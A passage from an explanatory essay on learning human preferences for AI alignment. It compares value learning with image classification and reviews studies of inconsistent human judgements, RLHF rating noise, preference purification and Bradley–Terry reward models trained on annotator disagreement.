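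Steiner replied that a classifier could equally be said to learn people's behaviour at categorising images, and that an AI which did exactly what a person would do would be a failure. Steiner also distinguished three meanings of "generalising well". A system may predict answers to new questions of the kind it trained on, as most image classifiers do. It may handle a different kind of question, such as writing 33 in binary after learning only from handwritten numbers up to 20. Or it may improve on flawed examples, like a program that learns an Atari game from human players and then plays better than they do. Progress on the first doesn't guarantee progress on the other two, which Armstrong's argument is mostly about.

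### Labels and actions

Someone who labels a photograph "dog" is judging what it shows, even if they are mistaken, but someone who walks into a coffee shop just wants coffee and isn't making a judgement about their own preferences.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of Alice, who would much rather go to a small bakery than to a fast-food place where she has to queue and overpay. The bakery is in a courtyard she can reach only by cutting through a building. The building is unlocked, but Alice doesn't know that, so she goes to the fast-food place. An observer who assumes she sees the city as it is will conclude that she prefers fast food.

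Standard inverse reinforcement learning makes this assumption. Given a person's path ζ, Rane and colleagues instead infer the reward function R together with T̃, the person's own picture of how the world responds to actions:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃).

The two methods were compared on simulated walkers in mazes. Some walkers knew that they could pass through notches in the walls, and others treated the walls as solid. One of the second group preferred a pink goal but could reach it in only one of three mazes, so it went to the yellow goal in the other two. The standard method confidently inferred that the walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred pink. When 100 people watched the same paths, their judgements were much closer to the joint method's inferences.

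In the worst case, the loss from the standard method's mistake grows in proportion to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This expression equals 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99.

However, the joint method was tested on an easy case. The simulation contained only two ways of seeing the mazes, and the walker's behaviour in one maze revealed its preference. An observer of real people has no complete list of the things they might have misunderstood. Engineers building an image classifier rarely need such a list, because their labellers have at least answered the question, though the photograph of the kidnapped friend is an exception. Engineers can also ask people what they prefer, as chatbot developers do, and the answers resemble image labels much more closely than behaviour does.

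### Examples that stop agreeing

Armstrong gave a simple example of how the same labels can fit many different features when he spoke to Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, in 2022. Suppose every training image shows either a 0 above another 0, labelled "zero", or a 1 above another 1, labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a classifier could use any of hundreds, such as the upper left curve of each zero. Which features are worth distinguishing depends on the images it is given later. If a new image shows a 0 above a 1, the label depends on whether the classifier uses the top digit or the bottom one. If the left half of a digit can change without the right half, the label may also depend on which half it uses.

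The same thing happens to concepts that people care about. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) treats extending a value as a special case of extending a concept, and uses death as an example. People once defined death as the heart stopping, which worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain always occurred together. A police AI with that definition would now arrest heart transplant surgeons for killing their patients. Examining more patients from before transplants existed could not have shown which sign to keep.

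Two people's preferences can also match in every familiar case but differ in unfamiliar ones. Steiner compares a person who wants to be healthy with a person who wants their body to stay as it is, organ by organ. With present technology, they might make all the same choices. With better technology, the first might be happy to become a cyborg, while the second would refuse. Steiner accepts that people who agree about everyday cases can disagree widely about trolley problems or visions of utopia.

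So in both tasks, the examples don't determine how to extend the category to new cases. The misread photograph shows a real cat, which could settle the question, but Armstrong told Filan that there is no comparable "true essence of human value" to find. If there were, a method for finding it would have to exist in theory. Without such an essence, theory guarantees neither success nor failure, and Armstrong did not conclude that extending values must fail. He counts the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women as a success, although it went well beyond what the sentence's writers intended.

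Moral realists, who think moral questions have right answers regardless of what anyone believes, would disagree about the essence. But even if they are right, nobody can look at a moral fact the way they can look at the cat, and the fact might not match what a particular person wants.

The contrast with images is also imperfect, because factual concepts can split too. Armstrong's example is temperature. The everyday idea of hot and cold days led to both the physicist's definition, which relates energy to entropy, and the study of how hot or cold people feel. It would be odd to ask which of the two is the real temperature.

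### Positive conscious experience

In his research agenda, Armstrong proposed grouping a person's partial preferences by similarity and then generalising them into full preferences, which compare all possible universes. He wrote that standard machine learning should already be able to do this, with all its usual problems. Wei Dai did not see how this was even close to possible. Dai values the existence of positive conscious experiences, but has no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one. Dai wrote that people use philosophical reasoning to try to work out what they mean by such a phrase. If we understood this reasoning better, perhaps we could teach it to an AI.

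Armstrong replied that the problem belonged to an earlier stage of the agenda, symbol grounding, which means working out what in the world a mental symbol refers to. He agreed that standard machine learning could not yet do this.

His account of symbol grounding is empirical. A variable inside an agent is a symbol for something outside it, within some set of environments, if knowing the variable lets us predict the outside thing well in those environments. In a laboratory, for example, a thermostat's internal variable predicts the room temperature. If somebody leaves the thermometer in the sun, the variable no longer predicts the room temperature, only the current in the wire from the thermometer.

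Armstrong is right that an AI can't generalise a preference for something without some idea of what that thing is. But dealing with the concept first doesn't make the problem easier. We can check a thermostat against a better thermometer, but no instrument measures whether a computer simulation is having a positive conscious experience. Armstrong also accepts that some concepts, such as "natural", are not well defined outside a narrow range of settings, and says that failing to apply them there is not really a failure to understand them. Dai may therefore be uncertain about a fact that is very hard to discover, if "positive conscious experience" is like temperature, or about a question that is itself fuzzy, if it is like "natural". Labelled examples don't help much in either case, because nobody can reliably label strange systems such as computer simulations.

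Armstrong and one of his readers disagreed about whether a single state of bliss, copied across the universe, would count as happiness. Armstrong argued that it would not, because a mind needs a sufficiently rich environment to interact with. The reader thought that a mind as simple as an animal's could probably be just as happy. More detail about how the copies worked would not obviously have settled the disagreement.

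By 2022 Armstrong was more hopeful about ordinary cases. He imagined an AI that learns about happiness from videos of happy people. The theory that people want more such videos fits its training data perfectly. But an AI with a good model of the world should also find the theory that real people exist and are sometimes happy, which fits the data far better than any theory about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. Armstrong said he strongly believed this but had not proved it. The claim seems plausible for human beings, but Dai asked about arbitrary physical systems. Language models can now follow and produce philosophical arguments, which they could not do when Dai raised the objection. That helps with the reasoning, but people still have no agreed way to judge whether the conclusions are right.

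### Healthy food

Not all image categories have a fact like the cat behind them. Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025), in *Agile Deliberation*, studied subjective ones such as "healthy food", which they contrast with "dogs, cars, or tomatoes". From interviews with five content moderation experts, they learned that people who define such categories begin with a rough idea and refine it by looking for borderline images. They built a system to help with this:

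1. The user names a category. The system suggests subcategories, such as fresh fruit or fried fast food, and the user decides whether each belongs.
2. The system finds a batch of images that share one difficulty, such as healthy dishes with creamy sauces.
3. The user labels them and can explain a label, for instance by saying that this salad has too much cream but a light drizzle would be fine.
4. A language model writes several revised definitions. The system keeps the one that agrees best with all the user's labels so far, and then looks for new borderline images.

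Nine people with no content moderation experience each did two sessions of about 90 minutes. In one they used this system, and in the other they searched for borderline images and edited the definition themselves. The second category was "paid to play", meaning images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. Each participant then labelled 200 new images. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only if a classifier finds most of the images the person accepts and includes few others.

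| Category and method | Score with the initial description | Score with the participant's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, new system | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play, by hand | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food, new system | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food, by hand | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The system raised the scores for both categories, though with so few people the exact figures mean little. The scores measure only whether the classifier matched the person's definition at the end of the session, so a person who had settled on a different definition could have got an equally good score.

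For healthy food, the same model using the same short description initially scored 0.48 with one group and 0.82 with the other. Participants in the first group accepted only about a third of the images that the model labelled healthy, while those in the second accepted almost three quarters. The first group may have happened to include stricter people, or seeing so many borderline images may have made them stricter.

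We can't tell which from the study. Wang and colleagues wanted each participant to define the same category with both methods, but ruled this out because the first session would already have fixed the boundary in the participant's mind.

This matters for a fairly obvious objection to Armstrong's analogy, that engineers can show an image again and again, while asking about a preference can change it. Armstrong warns in the agenda that a question can create a preference where there was none, and therefore relies on short hypothetical questions that disturb the person as little as possible. But asking also changed the participant's idea of healthy food, even though the images of food stayed the same between sessions. One participant who worked by hand said that "sometimes I don't know what is the borderline for my definitions".

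### Boundaries that move

Even a person's boundary between two colours can shift without them noticing. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, that ranged from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For some participants, blue dots became rarer after the first 200. These participants began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This happened even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer, and even when the researchers told them to be consistent and paid them for it.

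Levari and colleagues found the same pattern when people judged whether 800 computer-generated faces were threatening and whether 240 proposals for scientific studies were ethical. As clearly unethical proposals became rarer, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Perception and moral judgement look surprisingly alike here, but the researchers tried the warnings and payments only with the dots, so we don't know whether the shift in moral judgements would also persist despite them.

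Dots and research proposals differ in how anyone could correct the shift in people's judgements. The computer records a colour value for each dot, but the researchers had to use other people's ratings to place the proposals on a scale from ethical to unethical. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people recognise cancerous blood cells, points out that rarity usually has the opposite effect and makes people more reluctant to report a target. Which effect occurs can depend on whether people learn after each answer if it was right. A researcher can tell them this about a dot or a cell, but can only tell them whether others agree about a research proposal.

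The standard for calling a preference wrong is often another preference. A smoker who wishes not to want cigarettes has a meta-preference, and can use it to reject the craving. The category "dog" contains no comparable standard for where its own boundary should be. Armstrong's agenda uses meta-preferences to raise or lower the weight of ordinary preferences, without letting a vague wish to meet some formal standard override a strong love for a particular person.

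Meta-preferences give an AI a way to correct people without relying on an outside fact. But people state only a few of them, so the AI has to extend these to new cases too. Steiner was also doubtful about relying on them, because people often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous for an AI to act on.

### Who fills the gap

Steiner gave the commenter the example of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. Dropout helps image classifiers generalise because it favours smooth boundaries, and the categories people want usually have smooth boundaries. The extra accuracy comes from knowledge about the world that engineers have built into the training.

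Engineers can check a choice like this on labelled photographs held back from training. For preferences in unfamiliar situations, there may be no such labels, so the choice becomes partly a judgement about what people ought to want.

The commenter thought that people could do this part fairly easily. The system would find every reasonable way to generalise, construct examples on which these disagree, and keep asking people about them until it was confident. Engineers choose between a classifier for wolves and a classifier for snow in much the same way. Steiner doubted that the answers would be reliable enough, because people contradict themselves about unfamiliar moral cases and sometimes answer in ways that protect their self-image. The food study suggests that people may also have no answer until the system asks. The user then makes a decision, which the designers influence by choosing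 which examples the user sees.

### What is left of the argument

The premise that examples don't determine how to classify new cases holds for both tasks, and preferences may be the harder case. The premise that learning starts from human examples holds if engineers ask people for judgements, but it needs weakening for behaviour, which becomes evidence about preferences only after somebody has interpreted it. People can be wrong by their own standards in both tasks, but an AI that overrules someone about a preference usually can't point to anything like the cat in an image. The claim that designers fill the gap between examples and new cases is too narrow, because the people whose preferences are in question also fill some of it.

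Fuzziness probably matters more for preferences than for photographs of animals, where a sharper picture often removes the doubt. Mistakes also matter more if optimisation steers an AI towards them. But researchers developed most of their image-classifier methods using categories with known answers, so success on those categories is weaker evidence about preferences than Armstrong's comparison suggests. "Healthy food" is more like a preference than "dog" is, so tests on categories like it would be more informative.

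## Ways in which human judgements are unclear or inconsistent

Suppose someone in the healthy-food study had labelled the same creamy salad on ten different days and called it healthy on six of them. The salad might be a borderline case for this person, or they might have a clear view of it but sometimes click the wrong button. The right response to the split depends on what caused it, and we can't tell that from the labels alone.

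*Defining the ways human values are messy* (2018) explains four words Armstrong often uses to describe human values: contradictory, underdefined, changeable and manipulable. Values are contradictory when a person has firm opinions that conflict, such as enjoying food and wanting to be thin. They are underdefined when the person has no strong opinion and might answer a reworded question very differently. They are changeable because social pressure, new roles and new information shift them, often without the person noticing. They are manipulable because a capable person or an advanced AI could exploit weaknesses in human thinking to steer them. Armstrong sees no clear line between underdefined and contradictory values, since weak, conflicting opinions can become firmer.

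One reader replied that some of this isn't messy. A person who cared more about food than about weight, and then gained weight and fell ill, has a good reason to change priorities. The reader also suspected that people seem confused about their values mostly because they can't foresee consequences, and that anyone who could live through both outcomes of a choice would be much surer which they preferred. If so, much of the apparent fuzziness in people's values is uncertainty about consequences.

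### Five explanations for one record

The household robot asked about the castle on ten evenings and recorded "leave it" six times and "clear it" four times. At least five different situations could have produced this record.

| Explanation | What happened | What further questions would show |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | A parent always wanted the castle left, but on four evenings was on the phone and said the wrong thing | When the robot repeats the answer, the parent corrects it |
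| Wording or context | The robot sometimes asked "Shall I leave the castle?" and sometimes "Shall I clear the floor?", and the parent said yes to both | The answer stays the same if the wording does |
| Firm opinions that conflict | The parent cares about a tidy evening and about not spoiling a game, and a different concern wins on different evenings | The parent stands by both opinions but struggles to say which matters more |
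| No opinion | The parent doesn't care and answers out of politeness | The parent chooses "I don't mind" if the robot offers it |
| Disagreement | One parent answered on six evenings and the other on four | Each parent turns out to be consistent once the robot notes who is speaking |

Several of these can happen together, and a change of mind can look like any of them. If all four "clear it" answers came after somebody tripped over a block, the robot would need the dates to detect the change.

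The follow-up questions can also mislead. Repeating a person's answer back to them catches a mistake only if they notice it. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that people giving feedback to train AI systems did not notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences. A parent might therefore agree with an answer they never gave. Asking may also create an opinion the person didn't have before, as the healthy-food study suggested.

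### Who should get the kidney?

The simplest way to look for inconsistency is to ask the same question again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered so that people would be less likely to recognise them. In the larger of two studies, 52 people answered at least half of the questions.

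Three of the repeated pairs had an obvious answer, which people gave about 99 percent of the time. On the other three, the average participant made their own more common choice only 86 to 88 percent of the time.

In one of the hard pairs, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. They also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. About 53 percent of all answers favoured A. Most of this split came from disagreement between people who were each fairly consistent. The average participant gave their more frequent answer 86 percent of the time, whereas somebody who answered by tossing a coin twenty times would score about 59 percent.

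The 14 percent of answers in which people departed from their usual choice still need explaining. Slips that people notice immediately can't explain many of these, because people were asked to confirm every choice and went back in fewer than 2 percent of trials. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause, because the unusual answers took longer, at 13.7 seconds on average against 9.1 for this pair. The number of details to compare doesn't explain them either, since one of the obvious pairs also differed in all five.

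Whether people changed their answers seemed to depend on how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each detail and used these weights to score the patients. People changed their answers more often when the two patients' scores were close (the correlation between the score gap and consistency was 0.43).

The researchers also trained a separate model on each session. On average, two models of the same person agreed on 80 percent of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 73 percent for models of different people. The researchers then simulated people who always applied a fixed rule, and models of the same simulated person agreed on only 89 percent of pairs. Roughly half of the apparent change in people's principles from day to day could therefore come from the difficulty of learning those principles from 60 choices.

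*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study of 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people changed their answers between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. The decisions were hypothetical, and about a thousand other people failed an attention check or left early, so the figures come from fairly patient participants.

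Some people gradually relied more on whichever detail mattered most to them, while others kept changing how much weight they gave to each detail. The first group may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, in which case an AI should trust their early answers. Or they may have been working out what they thought, in which case it should trust their later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

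### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

Psychologists have known for decades that the form of a question can reverse the answer. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets like this one:

- The safe bet has a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1.
- The long shot has a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2.

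The safe bet and the long shot are both worth just under $4 on average. In the first experiment, 173 students chose between a safe bet and a long shot in each of six pairs. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Of these students, 127 (73 percent) asked more for the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but asking more for the safe bet, was rare. Most students said they felt more than a slight preference when choosing, so indifference doesn't explain the result.

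Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether random slips could explain it. Let p be the probability that someone truly prefers the safe bet, r the probability of a slip when choosing, and s the probability of a slip when naming prices. The share of answers that choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot should then be

b = p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s),

and the share with the opposite reversal should be

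c = pr(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − r)s.

If a is the share that favours the safe bet both times and d the share that favours the long shot both times, then r and s drop out and leave

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

The observed shares were a = 0.085, b = 0.425, c = 0.031 and d = 0.459, which makes the right-hand side about 0.29. But p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, so no rate of slips fits the data. If people were evenly divided between the bets, random slips would also produce the two kinds of reversal about equally often, but one was almost fourteen times as common as the other.

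Their explanation is that people use different methods to price a bet and to choose between two bets. To name a price, they start with the amount they could win and lower it to allow for the risk, but not by enough. Choosing between bets has no such starting point. In a second experiment with 49 pairs, people set higher prices on the long shot when its prize was larger, but the size of the prize had no effect on their choices. The size of the possible loss affected choices but not prices.

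In the third experiment, 14 students had good reason to be careful, because they played for real money, answered each question three times and heard their earlier answers before the final round. Eleven of them still reversed a preference at least once. Better foresight wouldn't have helped, since they could already see the odds and prizes. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same effect in an extended replication in Las Vegas.

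They then interviewed the eleven students and pressed them to change their answers. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. Three did so only after hearing about a money pump, a series of trades that each look acceptable but together lose money, and the remaining two refused.

In one interview transcribed by Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student had chosen a safe bet over a long shot all three times, but priced the safe bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein asked him to imagine buying the long shot for 550 points, swapping it for the safe bet he preferred, and selling that for 401. He saw at once that he would have lost 149 points and that she could repeat the trades. He said he might change something, but that pricing the long shot below 400 would be "just to make myself look rational", and he would still be happier playing the safe bet.

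The same pattern of answers therefore had different causes. Some students treated their reversal as a mistake once they saw it. This student accepted that his answers were inconsistent, but he couldn't find one he wanted to give up.

### Choosing differently on purpose

People may also vary their answers deliberately. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) had 80 students choose between lotteries. One question offered a lottery that paid 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens on the roll of a four-sided die, and another that paid 16, 16, 94 or 94. The students were paid for only one of these choices, which a computer picked at random, so they couldn't spread their risk by varying their answers.

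When researchers asked students to choose between the same lotteries several times, with other questions in between, 90 percent changed their answer to at least one question. This could have been forgetfulness or a change of mood. But in a later part, the researchers announced that they would ask each question three times in a row, and 71 percent of the students still varied their answers, almost always when neither lottery was clearly better. In a questionnaire afterwards, 79 percent of those who had varied their answers to these consecutive questions said they had done so deliberately, usually to hedge. Of all the students, 29 percent paid a small fee at least once to have a simulated coin flip determine their choice.

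Participants' explanations and the coin tosses make it more likely that they varied their answers deliberately, though Agranov and Ortoleva admit that tastes could in theory shift in the few seconds between questions. Half of the participants varied their answers in a short follow-up with ten times the stakes, and 42 percent did so when dividing money among participants.

*Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) reviews similar results from other researchers. Applicants to German universities had to submit several rankings at once, only one of which would count, and 14 percent submitted rankings that contradicted each other without any strategic reason. One possible explanation is that people cannot compare some options and would rather mix them. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney uses an experiment to separate the explanations, and attributes most mixing to randomness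 in choice and only a small share to incomplete preferences. Deliberate variation is therefore not reliable evidence that someone lacks a preference.

A person's less frequent answers are not necessarily errors. A parent who leaves the castle on some evenings and clears it on others may be trying to be fair to everyone in the house. If so, a robot that treated the four "clear it" answers as noise and always left the castle would undermine that fairness.

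### Answers without opinions

Surveys have a related problem, because people tend to answer questions even when they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several issues, the same people's answers at different times were only weakly related. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the same thing happens when people rate chatbot answers. Researchers have worked a great deal on combining these ratings, but the paper argues that they should first check whether the ratings express preferences at all.

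Researchers sorted ratings into four kinds and applied the scheme to PRISM, a collection of people's scores for chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which the same person scored an identical exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

| Kind of rating | What lies behind it | Example from PRISM | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | "Hello", followed by a friendly greeting, scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
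| Constructed preference | A judgement that the person forms on the spot from whatever seems relevant | A neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task, or a badly designed question | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, here one that had not fully settled | An AI's agreement with a claim about people who lead insurrections, scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

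Ghafouri and colleagues looked only at ratings that had already turned out to be inconsistent, so their result doesn't mean that 57 percent of all ratings are non-attitudes. They also relied heavily on content to classify the ratings, reasoning that there is little in a greeting to have a preference about. But a person might give a greeting 100 because nothing is wrong with it, and 50 on another day because there is nothing to praise. In that case the problem is with the question, because the person doesn't know what the scale means for greetings.

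To tell the kinds apart, the paper proposes four tests of whether a person's answers stay the same:

- at different times, which helps to detect non-attitudes
- when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, which helps to detect constructed preferences
- when the options appear in a different order
- across different questions about the same value

None of these would reveal that people understand a question differently. If one person thinks "helpful" means informative and another thinks it means emotionally supportive, both can be consistent and still seem to disagree, because they are judging different things.

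The researchers tried the wording test on PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a request to an AI would be. In 16.7 percent of 281 comparisons between requests with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different technical terms. The paper counts this as a constructed preference. It could also be that the person doesn't know how reactors work, and so may not realise that the two requests are equally dangerous. If so, an explanation would change the rating, and this would be a case of uncertainty.

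The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the other half. Leaving out highly inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is biased in one direction and will not average out. Another possible explanation is that people who score nearly everything close to 100 have much less room to be inconsistent than people with more moderate views. Filtering for consistency could then remove the moderates. The paper leaves open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

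Ghafouri and colleagues accept that inconsistent answers can carry information. A person who picks one answer over another in 75 percent of contexts may have a weak preference for it. The researchers insist only that a weak preference differs from having no preference, and from reacting to features, such as word order, that are unrelated to the person's values.

### Is there a consistent preference underneath?

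Behavioural economists know that people's choices are inconsistent, but many still want to use those choices to measure welfare, meaning what is good for people by their own standards. One popular approach, preference purification, treats inconsistencies as errors, corrects for them, and uses the consistent preferences that remain to measure a person's welfare.

Purified preferences can be defined as the ones a person would have if they pursued their own aims without error, even if nobody has ever held them. Critics object that the approach imagines a perfectly rational agent hidden inside every confused person, but this definition doesn't need that assumption. There is a good case for it. Six of the eleven students in the gambling interviews changed an answer as soon as someone explained the inconsistency. Those who don't change can lose money, and so do worse by their own standards, as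 the money pump showed. It would also be strange to respect people's aims while treating every slip and misreading as something they wanted.

*When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) provides the best evidence for purification. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked participants which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, and gave them an incentive to answer honestly. One such rule is that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z should also prefer x to z. About 60 percent selected all six standard rules, according to the appendix, while nearly two thirds selected none of the control rules, so participants weren't simply agreeing with everything. Participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider if their choices broke a rule they had selected. A majority wanted to follow the rules and revised their choices to fit. Nielsen and Rehbeck take this to mean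 that most violations were mistakes.

Thoma's *The precision fallacy* (2026) accepts, for the sake of argument, that rational people have precise and consistent preferences. The argument is that purification still doesn't follow:

1. A rational person has complete, stable and consistent preferences.
2. Somebody with fuzzy attitudes could adopt several different sets of such preferences, and each would fit those attitudes equally well.
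3. Rationality requires this person to adopt one of the sets, but doesn't determine which.
4. Until they have adopted one, no set is the correct measure of their welfare, which remains indeterminate within some range.

The fallacy is to infer from the first step that a precise measure of this person's welfare must already exist.

One of Thoma's examples is someone who is looking for a flat and cares about size, commute and closeness to nature.

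| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

If this person prefers whichever flat is better in more respects, they prefer D to C, E to D, and C to E. These preferences form a circle, so at least one has to change. But changing any one would remove the circle, and the person may have no view about how much extra space makes up for a longer commute.

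The same problem arises with risk, in a well-known puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people would rather have €250 million for certain than an 89 percent chance of €250 million, a 10 percent chance of €1.25 billion and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But they would also rather have a 10 percent chance of €1.25 billion than an 11 percent chance of €250 million. Let u be the utility of each amount in millions, with u(0) = 0. Subtracting 0.89u(250) from both sides of the first comparison shows that these people have

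0.11u(250) > 0.10u(1250),

while their other preference requires exactly the opposite. They can become consistent by taking more risk in the first case or less in the second. Thoma suspects that there is often no psychological fact about which would be truer to them.

Thoma agrees that an economist could let people decide for themselves how to revise their choices, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, but the economist would then have nothing left to purify. This would also be impractical for a whole population. And some people may pick a consistent set of preferences just to get on with their lives, while their underlying wishes stay as unclear as before. Nielsen and Rehbeck's results therefore support giving people a chance to revise their choices. They give much weaker support to an economist who works out the revisions on other people's behalf, because the revised choices may be new decisions.

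An economist who fills gaps in people's preferences may use their own values to do so. Thoma points out that discussions of nudging tend to assume that people who buy unhealthy food really prefer the healthy option. Some formal methods for correcting choices under risk push people towards risk neutrality, even though the standard theory allows people to be cautious.

None of this is an objection to correcting actual slips, since Thoma's argument applies only to people whose attitudes are fuzzy. How much everyday inconsistency comes from fuzziness is an empirical question, and these experiments only partly answer it. The gambling interviews suggest that slips and fuzzy attitudes are both common enough to matter.

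Thoma mentions an alternative by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. It ranks two options only if a person chooses consistently between them in different contexts, ignoring clear mistakes such as choices based on a false belief. A robot using this approach could conclude that the parents are better off with a clear floor at dinner than a cluttered one, while leaving the half-built castle unranked.

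## Representing unclear judgements in a reward model

A robot that left the castle unranked would need a way to record that two options have no ranking. Most reward models can't do this because they give every option a score, so either one option scores higher or the two are rated equally good.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Developers usually train a reward model on choices between two options, using a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option gets a score r, and the probability that somebody prefers A to B is

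P(A ≻ B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

This is the noisy-choice model from the smoker's case, with only two options and β fixed at 1. The logistic function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability, so a difference of 0 becomes 50 percent, 0.41 becomes 60 percent and 2.2 becomes 90 percent. Training adjusts the network until its scores make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The scores then give probabilities for pairs that nobody has compared. If people choose A over B and B over C 60 percent of the time each, the differences add up to 0.81, so people should choose A over C about 69 percent of the time.

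However, the formula represents each pair only by the difference in scores. Suppose 100 parents look at a photograph of the half-built castle, and 50 choose "leave it" while 50 choose "clear it". Quite different opinions could produce this split.

| What the parents think | What a robot should do |
|---|---|
| Both options are about equally good, so they pick one at random | Either |
| Half feel strongly that the castle should stay, and half that it should go | Find out which kind of parent it works for, or look for a compromise |
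| Nobody has a view, and they answer only because someone asked | Keep the decision open, or give them time to think |

The best-fitting scores are equal in all three cases, but equal scores accurately describe only the first. A tie differs from having no view because a small bonus should settle a tie. A parent who thinks the two options are equally good would clear the floor if offered a biscuit, but a parent with no view might hesitate just as much with the biscuit as without it.

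### How often annotators disagree

Split votes are common in the data that developers use. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the individual votes behind two collections of chatbot answers. In MultiPref, four people had judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five people had scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs, and the published version had left out the pairs with high disagreement. Even after the researchers set aside pairs on which everyone saw at most a slight difference, people disagreed about which answer was better in 39 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

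Three of the researchers examined 50 divided pairs from each collection to find out why annotators disagreed. The most common cause was a difference in length, which they found in 38 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs. When a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, for example, one answer had 356 words and the other had 53. About a fifth of the pairs involved an unclear request, such as "Pretend you are a postgresql server". In 14 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs, an answer contained a mistake, which some annotators may have missed or thought unimportant. A disagreement could have several causes, and the three researchers agreed only moderately well about them. Still, most of the disagreements look like differences of taste or interpretation, and few look like random slips.

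Developers usually replace annotators' votes on a pair of answers with the majority's choice. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained this way score the two answers nearly as far apart when annotators disagree as when they agree. One model, which predicted HelpSteer2 scores on a scale from 1 to 5, put the answers 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed and 1.34 points apart when they were strongly divided. A chatbot trained on such scores is rewarded almost as much for an answer that only some annotators prefer as for one that they all prefer.

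Language models that act as judges have the same problem. On MultiPref, one picked a winner in 73.8 percent of the pairs that people disagreed on and 73.1 percent of the pairs they agreed on. The researchers also looked at the most divisive prompts in an existing benchmark. Six of these were unclear requests where one chatbot asked the user what they meant, and that chatbot lost five of the six comparisons. A judge like this might give a poor mark to a household robot that asked the parents about the castle.

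### Soft labels, degrees and ties

The simplest remedy is to train on soft labels, as with the images in CIFAR10H. If three of five people prefer A, the label is 0.6, and training moves the difference in scores towards 0.41, where σ gives 0.6. Training on a unanimous vote would keep pushing the scores apart. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) object in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that soft labels preserve how people voted only as a smaller difference in scores. A small difference could mean that 60 percent of people firmly prefer A, or that everybody leans slightly towards A and picks it six times out of ten.

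In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, soft labels also made the reward model less confident overall but no better at telling which pairs would divide people. They trained a second Bradley–Terry model on every individual vote, which amounts to using soft labels. On agreed MultiPref pairs, the average probability it gave to the answer it scored higher was 0.67, compared with 0.79 for the model trained on majority labels. On pairs that most annotators called a tie, the average was 0.58, compared with 0.66.

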